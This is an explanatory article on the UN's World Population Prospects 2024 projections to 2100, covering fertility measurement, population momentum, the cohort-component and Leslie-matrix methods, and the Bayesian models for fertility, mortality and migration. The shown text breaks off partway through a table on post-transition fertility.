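# Population projections for 2100 and the social assumptions behind them

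## What does the United Nations say the world's population will be in 2100?

The United Nations projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to about 10.2 billion in 2100. These figures come from the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*. The Division estimates past populations for 237 countries and areas, projects each one to 2100 and adds up the results. It gives a 95 per cent probability that the world's population in 2100 will be between 9.0 and 11.4 billion. It puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

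These were still the UN's latest figures in late October 2026, when the UN Population Division's website presented the 2024 edition as its flagship report. The UN normally updates the series every two years, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). But in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research, Technology, and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics* (2026), a talk at the UN's Commission on Population and Development, the population researcher Robert Engelman gave mid-2027 as the likely date of the next edition.

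### Projections and forecasts

A projection is a calculation of future population from stated assumptions about births, deaths and migration. A demographer can publish one without believing it will come true. The UN, for instance, also calculates what would happen if every country's birth rates stayed at their 2023 level, and what would happen if all migration stopped. A forecast is a projection that its makers present as the most likely outcome.

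The 10.2 billion figure comes from the UN's medium scenario, which is built on the average of a large number of simulated paths for fertility, mortality and migration. The UN Population Division describes this scenario as the "most likely" trend and attaches probabilities to the results. That makes it a forecast in the ordinary sense, and it seems fair to judge it as one, although Our World in Data insists that the UN's numbers are "projections, not predictions" and Engelman gives his audience much the same warning.

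### How demographers measure fertility

Births are one of the main sources of uncertainty in a long projection, and they are usually measured by the total fertility rate, or TFR. This is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age of her childbearing years, she had children at the rate recorded for women of that age in a single year. The TFR for 2024 is the sum of that year's birth rates for women aged 15, 16, and so on up to 49. It doesn't describe any actual woman, because someone who was 20 in 2024 will be 35 in 2039, and her chance of having a child then will depend on conditions in 2039.

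Cohort fertility, by contrast, is the number of children that women born in a given year actually have by the end of their childbearing years. The drawback is having to wait until those years end, which for women born in 2000 will be about 2050.

The two measures differ when women start having children later. Suppose every woman in a country has exactly two children, but the average age of mothers rises by one year over a decade because each generation waits a little longer than the last. Some births are delayed until after the decade ends, so those ten years contain only about nine years' worth of births. The TFR drops to about 1.8, although every woman still ends up with two children. Once the average age stops rising, the TFR returns to 2.0.

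Something like this happened across the rich countries in the late twentieth century. TFRs there fell well below two, but according to *New cohort fertility forecasts for the developed world* (2012), a working paper from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, this was largely because women were having children later, not necessarily because they were having fewer. That paper is too old to settle whether more recent low birth rates have the same cause. In *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from Wpp 2024* (2025), UN demographers Gonnella, Kantorova and colleagues calculated lifetime fertility for women born between 1935 and 2055 in every country. They found that swings in yearly fertility often had little effect on completed family size and never changed it suddenly. For women born after the mid-1970s, however, lifetime totals partly depend on birth rates that the UN has projected,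 so some of that smoothness may come from the model.

The UN Population Division estimates that the world's total fertility rate fell from 3.31 in 1990 to 2.25 in 2024. It expects the rate to reach 2.1 in the late 2040s and keep falling. For 2100, it projects a rate of 1.89 in the countries that are expected to hold 82 per cent of the world's people by then, and about 1.4 in those whose populations had peaked by 2024. These figures imply a world rate of about 1.8 in 2100.

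### Replacement level, transition and momentum

A TFR of 2.1 is roughly the replacement level, the fertility at which each generation just replaces itself. It is above two partly because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 mothers need about 205 births to have 100 daughters, and partly because some daughters die before they can have children of their own. The replacement level is higher where many children die. More than half of all countries now have fertility below 2.1, and nearly a fifth, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, have fewer than 1.4 births per woman.

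Demographers see these differences between countries as stages of the demographic transition, the historical shift from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives. Death rates fall first, above all among infants and children, while families stay large, so the population grows fast. Later, birth rates fall too, growth slows, and the population eventually levels off or declines. The UN Population Division calls the transition universal and irreversible, and it organises its account of the century around the date at which each country's population peaks. That is a fair description of the past two centuries, but it is still an assumption about the next 75 years, though a well-supported one.

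World fertility should fall to replacement level in the late 2040s, but the population is projected to peak more than thirty years later. Most of the delay comes from population momentum, which is growth that continues after fertility falls to replacement level because many people are still young. These large young generations grow up and have children, while the people dying belong to smaller, older generations. Births therefore outnumber deaths for decades, even if each couple only replaces itself.

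To isolate the effect of population momentum, the UN's demographers run a projection in which fertility goes straight to replacement level, death rates stay constant and nobody migrates. Any growth that remains must come from the current age structure, which is largely the result of past births. By this measure, momentum accounts for 79 per cent of the world's growth between 2024 and 2054, or about 1.4 billion people. Falling death rates account for another 19 per cent, as life expectancy rises from 73.3 to 77.4 years. Fertility accounts for very little, because the world average stays close to replacement level throughout the period.

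Momentum can also make populations shrink. The UN Population Division projects that in countries whose populations have already peaked, the number of women aged 15 to 49 will fall by a third by 2054. Even if fertility in those countries rose to replacement level immediately, their combined population would be smaller in 2100 than it is today.

### Which countries grow and which shrink

The world total combines countries whose populations are shrinking with others that are still growing. In 63 countries and areas, with 28 per cent of the world's people, the population had peaked by 2024. Another 48, with 10 per cent, are expected to peak by 2054, and the other 126 are expected to keep growing after that. The table shows the UN Population Division's medium scenario for six countries, in millions of people.

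| Country | 2024 | 2054 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,419 | 1,215 | 633 |
| Italy | 59 | 50 | 35 |
| Germany | 85 | 77 | 71 |
| Brazil | 212 | 216 | 164 |
| Ethiopia | 130 | 238 | 366 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 108 | 235 | 429 |

China's projected population decline is the largest of any country. John Wilmoth, then head of the Population Division, put its current fertility at around one birth per woman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024). At that rate, each generation is about half the size of the one before. By 2100 China would have roughly the same population as in the late 1950s, but its people would be far older.

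The UN Population Division projects that India, already the most populous country, will remain so throughout the century. Its population will grow to about 1.7 billion in the early 2060s, then fall 12 per cent to about 1.5 billion in 2100. Nigeria's population will keep growing. The Division projects that 58.6 million Nigerians, or 12 per cent of the population, will be 65 or older in 2100, which implies a total close to half a billion. That would make Nigeria the fourth most populous country, behind India, China and Pakistan and ahead of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the United States.

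Italy and Germany both have low fertility, but Italy is projected to lose 40 per cent of its people by 2100 and Germany 16 per cent. Migration can greatly change the population of a single country, although it cancels out globally. The UN's demographers calculate that without immigration, the population of the United States in 2100 would be 36 per cent smaller than in the medium scenario.

Sub-Saharan Africa matters most to the world total. The UN projects that its population will grow from 1.2 billion in 2024 to 2.2 billion in 2054 and 3.3 billion in 2100. That increase of about 2.1 billion is slightly more than the world's net increase, so the population of the rest of the world will be about the same in 2100 as it is now, or slightly smaller. The world projection of 10.2 billion therefore depends heavily on how fast African fertility falls. Across the whole continent, fertility has fallen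 from almost seven children per woman in the 1970s to almost four, and Our World in Data reports that the UN expects it to be below three in 2050 and close to two by 2100. The UN's 95 per cent range for sub-Saharan Africa in 2100 is correspondingly wide, from 2.7 to 4.5 billion.

### Who uses the figures

Many other statistics depend on the UN's series, including about a quarter of the indicators for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The World Bank and the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, publish their own population projections, but Engelman notes that both rely on the UN's numbers. Matching totals from all three are therefore not independent confirmation.

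Governments use projections for economic planning, social protection, national security and environmental policy. Pensions are the clearest case. In countries whose populations have already peaked, the UN Population Division expects the share of people aged 65 or over to rise from 17 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2054. Anyone who will be 65 in 2054 was already 35 in 2024, so pension planners have to estimate only how many of these people will die or move away and how many younger workers will be there to support them. Governments of fast-growing countries have a more pressing need to plan for schools, clinics, housing and water. In the medium scenario, the population of the Democratic Republic of the Congo more than doubles by 2054, so its government would have to more than double spending on these services to maintain current spending per person.

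Climate researchers need population projections that extend further ahead, because the number of people affects demand for energy, food and land, and emissions and warming occur over a century or more. Much of their work uses the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five storylines of world development, each with its own population projection, separate from the UN's.

### What the UN has counted

The 2024 edition uses data from 1,910 censuses, 3,189 surveys and the birth and death registers of 169 countries, but coverage is uneven. The UN Population Division had a census or register count from 2019 or later for 114 of its 237 countries and areas. Those 114 hold 54 per cent of the world's people. For 23 of the 237, the latest count was more than fifteen years old. Data on births are more recent, with figures collected in 2019 or later for all but 40 countries. Data on deaths arrive slowly. When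 the Division compiled the edition, it had near-complete death registration for 2023 from only five countries, which account for 1 per cent of the world's deaths.

Some of the largest gaps in the data are in countries with large populations. India last held a census in 2011 and didn't begin another until 2026. Nigeria's last census was in 2006, and Engelman reports that its government postponed the next one twice and then failed to hold the one it had announced for 2025. Also in 2025, the US government stopped paying for demographic surveys it had supported for forty years, and the Gates Foundation has replaced only part of the funding. Even the figure of 8.2 billion for 2024 is therefore partly an estimate, though errors in it are small compared with how much the population could change by 2100.

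The UN's projection of 10.2 billion people in 2100 relies much less on counts of people already alive than nearer-term projections do. Everyone under 76 in 2100 will have been born after 2024, as will nearly all women giving birth from the mid-2070s onwards. Demographers project their numbers by assuming that fertility will keep falling where families are still large and recover slightly where it is now very low, and that people will continue to live longer. Engelman describes projections of this kind as based on "surprise-free futures".

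## How are births, deaths and migration turned into a population for 2100?

The UN's demographers project each country's population one year at a time. They start with the number of males and females at each age on 1 January, subtract the people they expect to die during the year, add the babies they expect to be born, and adjust for migration. That gives the population on the next 1 January, and they repeat the calculation from there to the end of the century. This is called the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same year, and the components are births, deaths and migration. The UN Population Division has used the method for its country projections since 1963.

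The calculation is only bookkeeping, but it needs birth, death and migration rates for every year until 2100. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, call supplying these rates "the hard part" and attribute most of the uncertainty about future population to it.

### One year, step by step

The first step is to calculate how many people survive the year. Everyone who does moves up one age, so the number of 41-year-old women next January is the number of 40-year-old women this January multiplied by their chance of surviving the year. Do the Math's *Peak Population Projections*, a physicist's reconstruction of the UN's calculation for six world regions, reports that typically about 998 of every 1,000 males in their late teens live another year, compared with about 830 of every 1,000 in their late eighties.

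Demographers next calculate births by multiplying the number of women at each age by the birth rate for that age. In the United States in 2017, for example, there were 10.99 million women aged 30 to 34, and they had 100.3 births per thousand, or 1.10 million babies. The same calculation for every five-year age group from 15 to 49 gives a total of 3.9 million babies. These rates correspond to a total fertility rate (TFR) of 1.76.

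For future years, the demographers reverse the order, first projecting the TFR with a statistical model of how fertility has fallen elsewhere and then dividing each year's TFR among mothers' ages. In most countries, they assume that the age pattern gradually moves from its recent national trend towards a common pattern in which the average age of mothers is between 30 and 32. Where mothers are already older than that on average, as in Italy, Spain and South Korea, they keep the 2023 pattern.

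Demographers then divide the babies into boys and girls, because only the girls can later give birth. About 105 boys are usually born for every 100 girls, but the ratio is higher where parents who prefer sons use sex-selective abortion. The UN Population Division puts it at about 110 in the East and South-East Asian countries whose populations have peaked, so replacement-level fertility is slightly higher there.

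Finally, the demographers add or subtract net migrants of each age and sex. Doing this at the end of the year makes it easier to check that one country's gains match other countries' losses.

### The same calculation in symbols

Raftery and colleagues set out a simplified version for women only. Take three age groups, each as long as one step of the calculation. Let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be the numbers of young, middle-aged and old women now, and let $w_1'$, $w_2'$ and $w_3'$ be the numbers one step later. For each group $i$, let $s_i$ be the proportion who survive the step, $h_i$ the net number of migrants, and $d_i$ the number of daughters per woman who are born during the step and live to the end of it. Then

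$$w_1' = d_1 w_1 + d_2 w_2 + d_3 w_3 + h_1$$

$$w_2' = s_1 w_1 + h_2$$

$$w_3' = s_2 w_2 + s_3 w_3 + h_3$$

The oldest group has no upper age limit, so it keeps its own survivors as well as gaining those of the group below. The three lines fit into one matrix equation:

$$\begin{bmatrix} w_1' \\ w_2' \\ w_3' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} d_1 & d_2 & d_3 \\ s_1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & s_2 & s_3 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \\ w_3 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} h_1 \\ h_2 \\ h_3 \end{bmatrix}$$

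However many age groups there are, births fill the top row of the square matrix, and survival fills the entries just below the diagonal and the bottom right corner. The rates can change at every step. Leslie published this form in 1945, and demographers call it a Leslie matrix. The UN's version is larger but works the same way. It has two sexes, one-year steps and single years of age up to 130.

### A worked example

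Imagine a country with 400 million people under 30, 300 million aged 30 to 59 and 100 million aged 60 to 89. Nobody migrates, every woman has all her children on her thirtieth birthday, and everyone dies at 90, apart from the few early deaths already allowed for in a replacement level of 2.1. Thirty years is then one step of the calculation. If the TFR is 1.8, each generation is 1.8/2.1, or 0.857, times the size of the last, and the first step is

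$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.857 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 400 \\ 300 \\ 100 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 343 \\ 400 \\ 300 \end{bmatrix}$$

After thirty years, the 400 million young people are middle-aged and have had 343 million children, the 300 million middle-aged people are old, and the 100 million old people have died. The total has risen from 800 million to 1,043 million. After sixty years there are 294 million young, 343 million middle-aged and 400 million old people, and after ninety years there are 252, 294 and 343 million. The table gives the total population, in millions, at this and two other levels of fertility.

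| TFR | Start | After 30 years | After 60 years | After 90 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 800 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 1.8 | 800 | 1,043 | 1,037 | 889 |
| 1.2 | 800 | 929 | 759 | 434 |

In the top row, the population grows by half through momentum alone, since each generation only replaces itself. Even at a TFR of 1.2, the country grows by 16 per cent in the first thirty years. By the end of the second step, the large young generations have grown old, and the generations after them are smaller because of low fertility.

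In the long run the starting age structure stops mattering, and each generation is about TFR/2.1 times the size of the last. After three generations, a TFR of 1.8 leaves about 63 per cent of the original number, which is (1.8/2.1)³. A TFR of 1.6 leaves about 44 per cent and a TFR of 1.2 about 19 per cent. Three generations take roughly ninety years, a little longer than the time left to 2100. With thirty-year generations, a country that stays at 1.8 eventually shrinks by about 0.5 per cent a year, and one that stays at 1.2 by about 1.8 per cent. If women have their children later, generations are longer and the decline is slower.

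### Where the starting numbers come from

The UN's figures for the present come from the same calculation as its projections. The UN Population Division starts with an estimated population for 1950, uses estimates of births, deaths and migration to calculate the population in later years, and compares the result with the next census. If the two don't match, its analysts revise the estimates, or occasionally the starting population, and run the calculation again. They work from census to census until they reach the present. A new census can therefore change the UN's figures for much earlier years.

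Censuses need correcting too, because they miss some people, especially young children, and count others twice. Many people also round their ages to a number ending in 0 or 5. Statisticians measure the errors in some censuses with a second survey, but the UN had results from such surveys for only 320 of the 1,910 censuses in its 2024 edition. For the rest, its analysts predict the error from a country's schooling, income and child mortality. They also compare the count of young children with the number they would expect the country's women to have had. Where there is no recent census, vaccination records, school enrolment and voter rolls can give a rough minimum number of people at particular ages.

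Some of the weakest starting figures are for countries with large projected populations in 2100. The last census available to the UN was from 1984 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2006 for Nigeria and 2007 for Ethiopia. In the medium scenario these three countries have about 1.3 billion people in 2100, an eighth of the world total. Because each step of the calculation is a multiplication, an error in the starting population carries through in proportion. If there are 10 per cent more Congolese at every age than the UN estimates, and the UN's rates are right, its projection for the country in 2100 is about 43 million too low. That is a serious error for the Congo but less than half a per cent of the world's population. The UN's prediction intervals do not account for this kind of error.

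The analysts use a birth register only if it includes at least 60 per cent of births. Where no register qualifies, they rely mainly on surveys that ask women about the children they have had. The sources often give different figures, so a statistical model estimates the typical error of each type of source and corrects for it.

Deaths are harder to count, especially among adults. For 120 countries, the analysts had death rates by age that they considered reliable enough to use directly. For the other 117, they fitted standard patterns of mortality to the data they had, such as child deaths and the survival of survey respondents' brothers and sisters. For nine of those countries, they chose the pattern using child mortality alone.

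Migration data are the poorest of the three, because few countries record how many people arrive and leave. Analysts often estimate net migration by taking the population growth between two censuses, subtracting births and adding back deaths. Any error in the censuses or in the estimates of births and deaths therefore carries over into the migration estimate.

### How long people will live

The UN bases its model of mortality on how life expectancy has usually risen in the past. It rises slowly at first, as hygiene and nutrition improve, then quickly as vaccines, clean water and basic medicine save children, each of whom may gain sixty years or more. The gains then slow again because most of the remaining deaths are from diseases of old age, and curing one of those adds fewer years.

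The model therefore makes the next gain in women's life expectancy depend on the level already reached. If $\ell_t$ is that level, then $\ell_{t+1} = \ell_t + g(\ell_t) + e_t$, where $e_t$ is a random disturbance. Raftery and colleagues give the expected gain as

$$g(\ell) = \frac{k}{1+e^{-A_1(\ell-\Delta_1-A_2\Delta_2)/\Delta_2}} + \frac{z-k}{1+e^{-A_1(\ell-\Delta_1-\Delta_2-\Delta_3-A_2\Delta_4)/\Delta_4}}$$

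As life expectancy rises, the first fraction climbs from near zero to $k$, which is roughly the gain in the fastest period. The second fraction then brings the total back down to $z$, the slower gain that continues at high life expectancies. The four $\Delta$ terms determine the life expectancies at which these changes happen, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are constants. The demographers estimate a separate curve for each country, partly from its own record since 1950 and partly from the experience of all other countries.

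The value of $z$ matters a great deal in a projection to 2100, because more and more countries reach the stage where it applies. The UN Population Division limits it so that women's life expectancy in the leading countries rises by about 1.25 years per decade. It chose that pace because the age of the oldest women to die each year in countries such as Sweden and Norway has risen at about the same rate since 1970. The curve never levels off, but it does not account for a treatment that greatly slowed ageing. For men, the demographers project the gap in life expectancy between the sexes and subtract it from the figure for women.

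The analysts also used judgement here. They thought the model's results were too optimistic for 56 countries, including Nigeria, Brazil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and too pessimistic for 24, including Japan and Pakistan. In each case they adjusted the curve using the experience of the leading countries in the region. They left the pandemic years out of the estimation and assumed that every country had returned to its earlier path by 2024.

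The cohort-component method needs a death rate for every age, so each projected life expectancy has to be converted into a set of rates. *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections* (Ševčíková, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes how to do this with the Lee–Carter model, in which the logarithm of the death rate at age $x$ is $a_x + b_x\kappa_t$. Here $a_x$ is the country's usual pattern of mortality by age, $\kappa_t$ is the overall level of mortality in year $t$, and $b_x$ measures how strongly the death rate at each age responds to changes in that level. A computer adjusts $\kappa_t$ until the resulting life expectancy matches the projected one. Because improvements in mortality shift towards older people once life expectancy is high, Ševčíková and colleagues let $b_x$ change gradually after life expectancy passes 80. The UN now uses a version of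 this method for the 25 countries with the best data, and typical patterns from other countries for nearly all the rest.

### Who will move

Wars, booms and changes in law can reverse migration within a few years, and the UN Population Division concedes that any long-range assumption about it is "virtually guaranteed to prove incorrect". In 2024, for the first time, it used a probabilistic model of migration for every country. The model treats a country's net migration rate, $r_t$, as something that wanders around a long-run average, $\mu$:

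$$r_{t+1} = \mu + \varphi\,(r_t - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

A country with unusually high immigration this year will probably have somewhat high immigration next year too, because $\varphi$ carries over part of the difference from the average. The random term $\varepsilon_t$ then moves the rate up or down. The demographers run the model 2,000 times for each country, convert the rates into numbers of people, and adjust those numbers so net migration adds up to zero across the world each year.

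They overrode this model too where they found its results implausible. They set the long-run migration rate themselves for 32 countries. For example, they assumed that Mexico would lose 0.8 people per thousand to migration each year until 2100. For countries with recent refugee movements, they chose a date by which migration would return to normal (2026 for Ukraine) and often assumed that two thirds of the refugees would go home.

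The demographers then use the cohort-component method to combine the three components. For the medium scenario, they run it once, with the average paths for fertility and life expectancy and the median path for migration. For the prediction intervals, they run it 2,000 times per country, each time with a different simulated path for each component.

### Half a child more or less

Fertility has much more influence on the world total in 2100 than mortality or migration. Migration can change the total only indirectly, for example if people move from places with large families to places with small ones and then have fewer children.

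Mortality affects the total mainly by changing how long older people live. Most girls already survive to have children, so fewer early deaths would add little to the next generation. In Do the Math's model, replacement-level fertility is 2.125 at 2023 death rates and 2.07 if nobody dies before the age of 50. Preventing every death before 50 would therefore enlarge the next generation about as much as an extra 0.05 children per woman.

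The same model projects a population of 10.27 billion in 2100 under the assumptions of an earlier edition of the UN projections. If survival rates instead stay at their 2023 level through 2100, it projects 8.86 billion, 1.4 billion fewer. The model is cruder than the UN's because it works with regions instead of countries, but with the UN's assumptions it reproduces the UN's projected population peak to within two years and 50 million people.

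A modest change in fertility has a far larger effect. Two of the UN's thirteen scenarios assume that women everywhere have half a child more (the high scenario) or half a child less (the low scenario) than in the medium scenario. The difference is phased in, at a quarter of a child from 2024 to 2028, 0.4 from 2029 to 2033, and half a child from 2034 onwards. Mortality and migration are the same as in the medium scenario. *UN population scenarios* (Nater, 2024), written for the advocacy group Population Connection, reports a world population in 2100 of 14.4 billion in the high scenario and just under 7 billion in the low one, compared with 10.2 billion in the medium one. World fertility at the end of the century is 2.32 children per woman in the high scenario and 1.36 in the low one.

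The gap between the two scenarios grows from about 0.2 billion people in 2030 to 1.5 billion in 2050 and more than 7 billion in 2100. At first, the scenarios differ only in the number of small children. From the 2050s, those children are having children themselves, so the high scenario has both more mothers and more births per mother.

Compounding also makes the increase larger than the decrease. Half a child more per woman adds about 4.2 billion people, while half a child less removes about 3.2 billion. The generation rule gives the same pattern. Over three generations, a TFR of 2.6 raises the original number by 90 per cent, and a TFR of 1.6 lowers it by 56 per cent.

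Fertility already differs between countries by much more than half a child, from below 0.75 births per woman in South Korea to more than four in parts of Africa. But it would be remarkable for fertility to shift by half a child in every country at once, in the same direction and for the rest of the century. The UN attaches no probability to either scenario, and its 95 per cent interval for world population, 9.0 to 11.4 billion, is much narrower than the gap between the two scenarios.

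Much smaller changes in fertility also affect the population in 2100. In another of the UN's scenarios, girls under 18 stop having children immediately and nothing else changes. According to Nater, that lowers world fertility in 2024 from 2.25 to 2.18 births per woman and results in a population of 9.8 billion in 2100, about 400 million fewer than in the medium scenario. In two further scenarios, births to teenagers fall quickly instead of stopping. The 2100 population is 9.4 billion if the women never have the births they avoided as teenagers, and 9.7 billion if they have half of them ten years later.

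## How does the UN forecast how many children women will have?

The UN's demographers forecast fertility from past fertility alone, without data on schooling, contraception, income or religion. Their statistical model uses every country's yearly total fertility rates since 1950 to simulate 2,000 paths to 2100 for each country. The average of a country's paths is its fertility in the medium scenario. The UN Population Division acknowledges that this method implicitly assumes that the conditions behind past fertility declines will persist.

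*Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries* (Alkema, Raftery and colleagues, 2011) set out the original version of the UN's model. The model relies only on the order of events, which most demographers agreed on even though they still argued about why birth rates fall. Some stressed economic development and education, while others stressed falling child mortality, contraceptive programmes or the spread of new ideas.

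### Three phases and the rules that date them

In phase I, before the transition, women typically have six or seven children each. In phase II, fertility falls. In phase III, fertility is low, and the TFR may recover a little and then fluctuates around some long-run level. Every country has now left phase I, so forecasters need to model only phases II and III.

Fixed rules determine when each phase starts. If a country's TFR has stayed below 5.5 since 1950, the demographers assume its decline began before 1950. For other countries, Alkema and colleagues start phase II at the most recent peak within half a child of the country's highest TFR. They considered a common alternative, which counts a decline as started only once the TFR has fallen by 5 per cent, but it dated the start of Mozambique's decline to 1995–2000, long after fertility there had begun to drop.

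A country enters phase III when its five-year average TFR has risen twice in a row while staying below 2. A country with successive averages of 1.32, 1.38 and 1.45 has entered phase III, but it would not have if the last average were 1.35. According to the UN Population Division, 39 countries or areas had entered phase III by 2023, including China, Japan, Germany, Italy, Russia and the United States. South Korea has the lowest fertility of any large country, but the model still places it in phase II, the same phase as Nigeria.

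Countries can also drop off the list. Singapore and the United Kingdom were among the 20 that Alkema and colleagues placed in phase III, but neither is among the 39 in the 2024 edition. This is probably because the UN has since revised its estimates of past fertility and now calculates the five-year averages from annual figures, which can erase a small rise.

### How fast fertility falls

In most countries the fall in fertility gathers speed soon after it starts, then slows as the average family approaches two children. The model therefore makes the expected fall in any year depend on the level that fertility has reached. If $f$ is the TFR, the expected fall is

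$$g(f) = \frac{d}{1+e^{-\frac{2\ln 9}{\Delta_3}(f-\Delta_4-0.5\Delta_3)}} - \frac{d}{1+e^{-\frac{2\ln 9}{\Delta_1}(f-U+0.5\Delta_1)}}$$

where $U = \Delta_1+\Delta_2+\Delta_3+\Delta_4$. This is a double-logistic function, the same type of curve that the UN uses for life expectancy. While fertility is high, the first fraction is close to $d$, the fastest possible fall. It shrinks towards zero as fertility gets low, which slows the decline. The second fraction cancels most of the first when fertility is still near its starting level, which gives the decline its slow start. The factor $2\ln 9$ makes each fraction go from 10 to 90 per cent of $d$ over a range exactly $\Delta_1$ or $\Delta_3$ wide.

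The table explains the parameters and gives each an invented value.

| Parameter | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | Upper limit on the yearly fall | 0.16 |
| $U$ | TFR at which the decline starts | 7.0 |
| $\Delta_1$ | Range of TFR over which the decline speeds up | 1.5 |
| $\Delta_2$ | Range over which it runs at more than 80 per cent of $d$ | 2.0 |
| $\Delta_3$ | Range over which it slows down | 2.0 |
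| $\Delta_4$ | TFR at which it has slowed to 10 per cent of $d$ | 1.5 |

With these values, the TFR is expected to fall by 0.016 children a year when it is 7, 0.14 at 5.5, 0.16 at 4.5, 0.14 at 3.5, 0.08 at 2.5 and 0.016 at 1.5. It takes about 22 years to fall from 5.5 to 2.5, and then nearly 30 years to fall from 2.5 to 1.5.

Real countries don't follow a smooth curve, so the model adds a random term. If $f_t$ is the TFR in year $t$, then

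$$f_{t+1} = f_t - g(f_t) + e_t$$

The random term is usually largest when the TFR is between four and five, where countries have differed most from their curves.

The original model worked in five-year steps. The UN moved to single years in its 2022 edition, and this exposed a problem, because a country that departs from its curve one year usually does so the next year too. Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery (2022), in *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate*, found a correlation of about 0.7 between one year's departure and the next in some major countries. They therefore let part of each departure carry over:

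$$e_t = \phi\, e_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random disturbance. If $\phi$ is 0.7 and fertility falls by 0.05 more than expected this year, the model predicts an extra fall of 0.035 next year and about 0.025 the year after. Without this carryover, above-forecast and below-forecast years would cancel out too quickly and the simulated paths would stay too close together.

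### How a country with little data borrows from the others

Each country has its own curve with five parameters, and few countries have a long enough record to determine them. When Alkema and colleagues built the model, no country had data on more than 11 five-year changes in fertility, and many had fewer.

The demographers used a Bayesian hierarchical model. In a Bayesian model, they start with a range of plausible values for each parameter and revise it using the data. The model is hierarchical because they also estimate that starting range, using data from all countries. The result for each country is roughly a weighted average of a world pattern and the country's own record.

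A simplified version with one parameter shows how the weights work. Suppose that the fastest yearly fall averages $m$ across the world and varies between countries with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A country's own record suggests a value of $x$, with a standard error of $s$. The combined estimate is

$$\frac{m/\sigma^2 + x/s^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/s^2}$$

As an illustration, suppose $m$ is 0.14, $\sigma$ is 0.04 and $x$ is 0.08. If the country's decline has only just begun and $s$ is also 0.04, the two sources count equally and the estimate is 0.11. After several decades, $s$ might fall to 0.01, which would give an estimate of 0.084, based almost entirely on the country's own data. The real model combines the sources in this way for all the parameters at once and keeps the whole range of plausible values.

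Alkema and colleagues found that Thailand's fertility fell by up to about one child per woman in five years, and India's by no more than about 0.4. For Mozambique, where they had seen only the beginning of the decline, the 95 per cent interval for the fastest fall ran from about 0.3 to 0.8 children per five years. Their model required in advance only that a country's fastest fall lie between 0.25 and 2.5 children per five years. The upper limit is a little above the fastest fall on record, about two children in five years in China.

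The UN's fertility forecast for a country gives no extra weight to the experience of its neighbours. The published model has only two levels, the country and the world, so Mozambique's forecast depends as much on Thailand's history as on Zimbabwe's. The United Nations' *World Population to reach 10 billion by 2100* (2011), a press release for the 2010 edition, instead describes a model in which regional experience counts for more than global experience. Alkema and colleagues considered adding regions but decided against it because neighbouring countries can behave very differently. Fertility had fallen fast in Zimbabwe, for example, but had hardly begun to fall in Mozambique next door.

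Before the 2010 edition, a UN analyst chose one of three standard curves for each country. None of them described a decline as slow as Mozambique's. The UN's 2008 edition projected a TFR of 2.4 there for 2045–2050, compared with 2.6 from the new Bayesian model and 3.2 from the US Census Bureau. The 2008 projections were also lower than the Bayesian model's in most other high-fertility countries, and Raftery and colleagues report that the switch to the new model slowed the UN's projected decline in African fertility. The new method depends less on an analyst's choice, but it still assumes that African countries will follow the general pattern seen elsewhere, at a pace based partly on their own records.

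### When past fertility is uncertain too

At first the demographers treated the UN's estimates of past fertility as exact. That is reasonable for the 80 or so countries with long-established birth registers, but not for the other 120 or so, where different sources can disagree by more than half a child. Liu and Raftery (2018), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*, added a level to the model to deal with this. For each observation $y$ from a given source,

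$$y = f + \delta + \text{random error}$$

where $f$ is the true TFR and $\delta$ is the usual bias of that type of source in that country. Both the bias and the typical size of the random error depend on where the figure comes from and how statisticians calculated it.

In Nigeria, for instance, Liu and colleagues estimate that one group of survey figures is about 0.64 children per woman too low, while another group, calculated indirectly from a different series of surveys, is about 0.37 too high. After correcting for these errors, their example puts Nigeria's TFR in 2019 at 5.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 to 6.3. Simulated paths for Nigeria therefore start from different points in that range, whereas paths for a country with a good birth register all start from nearly the same point.

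When Liu and Raftery tested the model on years they had held back, the older version's prediction intervals contained the actual outcome slightly too rarely, and the new version's contained it about as often as they should. The UN has allowed for uncertainty about past fertility since its 2022 edition. This can't remove consistent errors in the UN's own estimates, because Liu and Raftery measure each source's bias against those estimates and assume they are right on average. If the UN's analysts have consistently overestimated Nigerian fertility, the corrected figures will also be too high.

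### What happens after the decline

In phase III the model is simpler and has the same form as the UN's model of migration:

$$f_{t+1} = \mu + \rho\,(f_t - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

Fertility drifts towards its long-run level, $\mu$. The persistence, $\rho$, is the share of the gap between fertility and $\mu$ that remains a year later. This is a first-order autoregressive model.

As an illustration, take a country with a TFR of 1.2, a long-run level of 1.6 and an annual persistence of 0.95, and leave out the random disturbances. The gap is 0.4, and after one year 95 per cent of it remains, so the TFR rises to $1.6 - 0.38 = 1.22$. After 20 years the TFR is

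$$1.6 - 0.4 \times 0.95^{20} \approx 1.46$$

Half of the gap closes in about 13.5 years. The table compares this path with two others, which are also illustrative.

| Long-run level | Annual persistence | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.57 |
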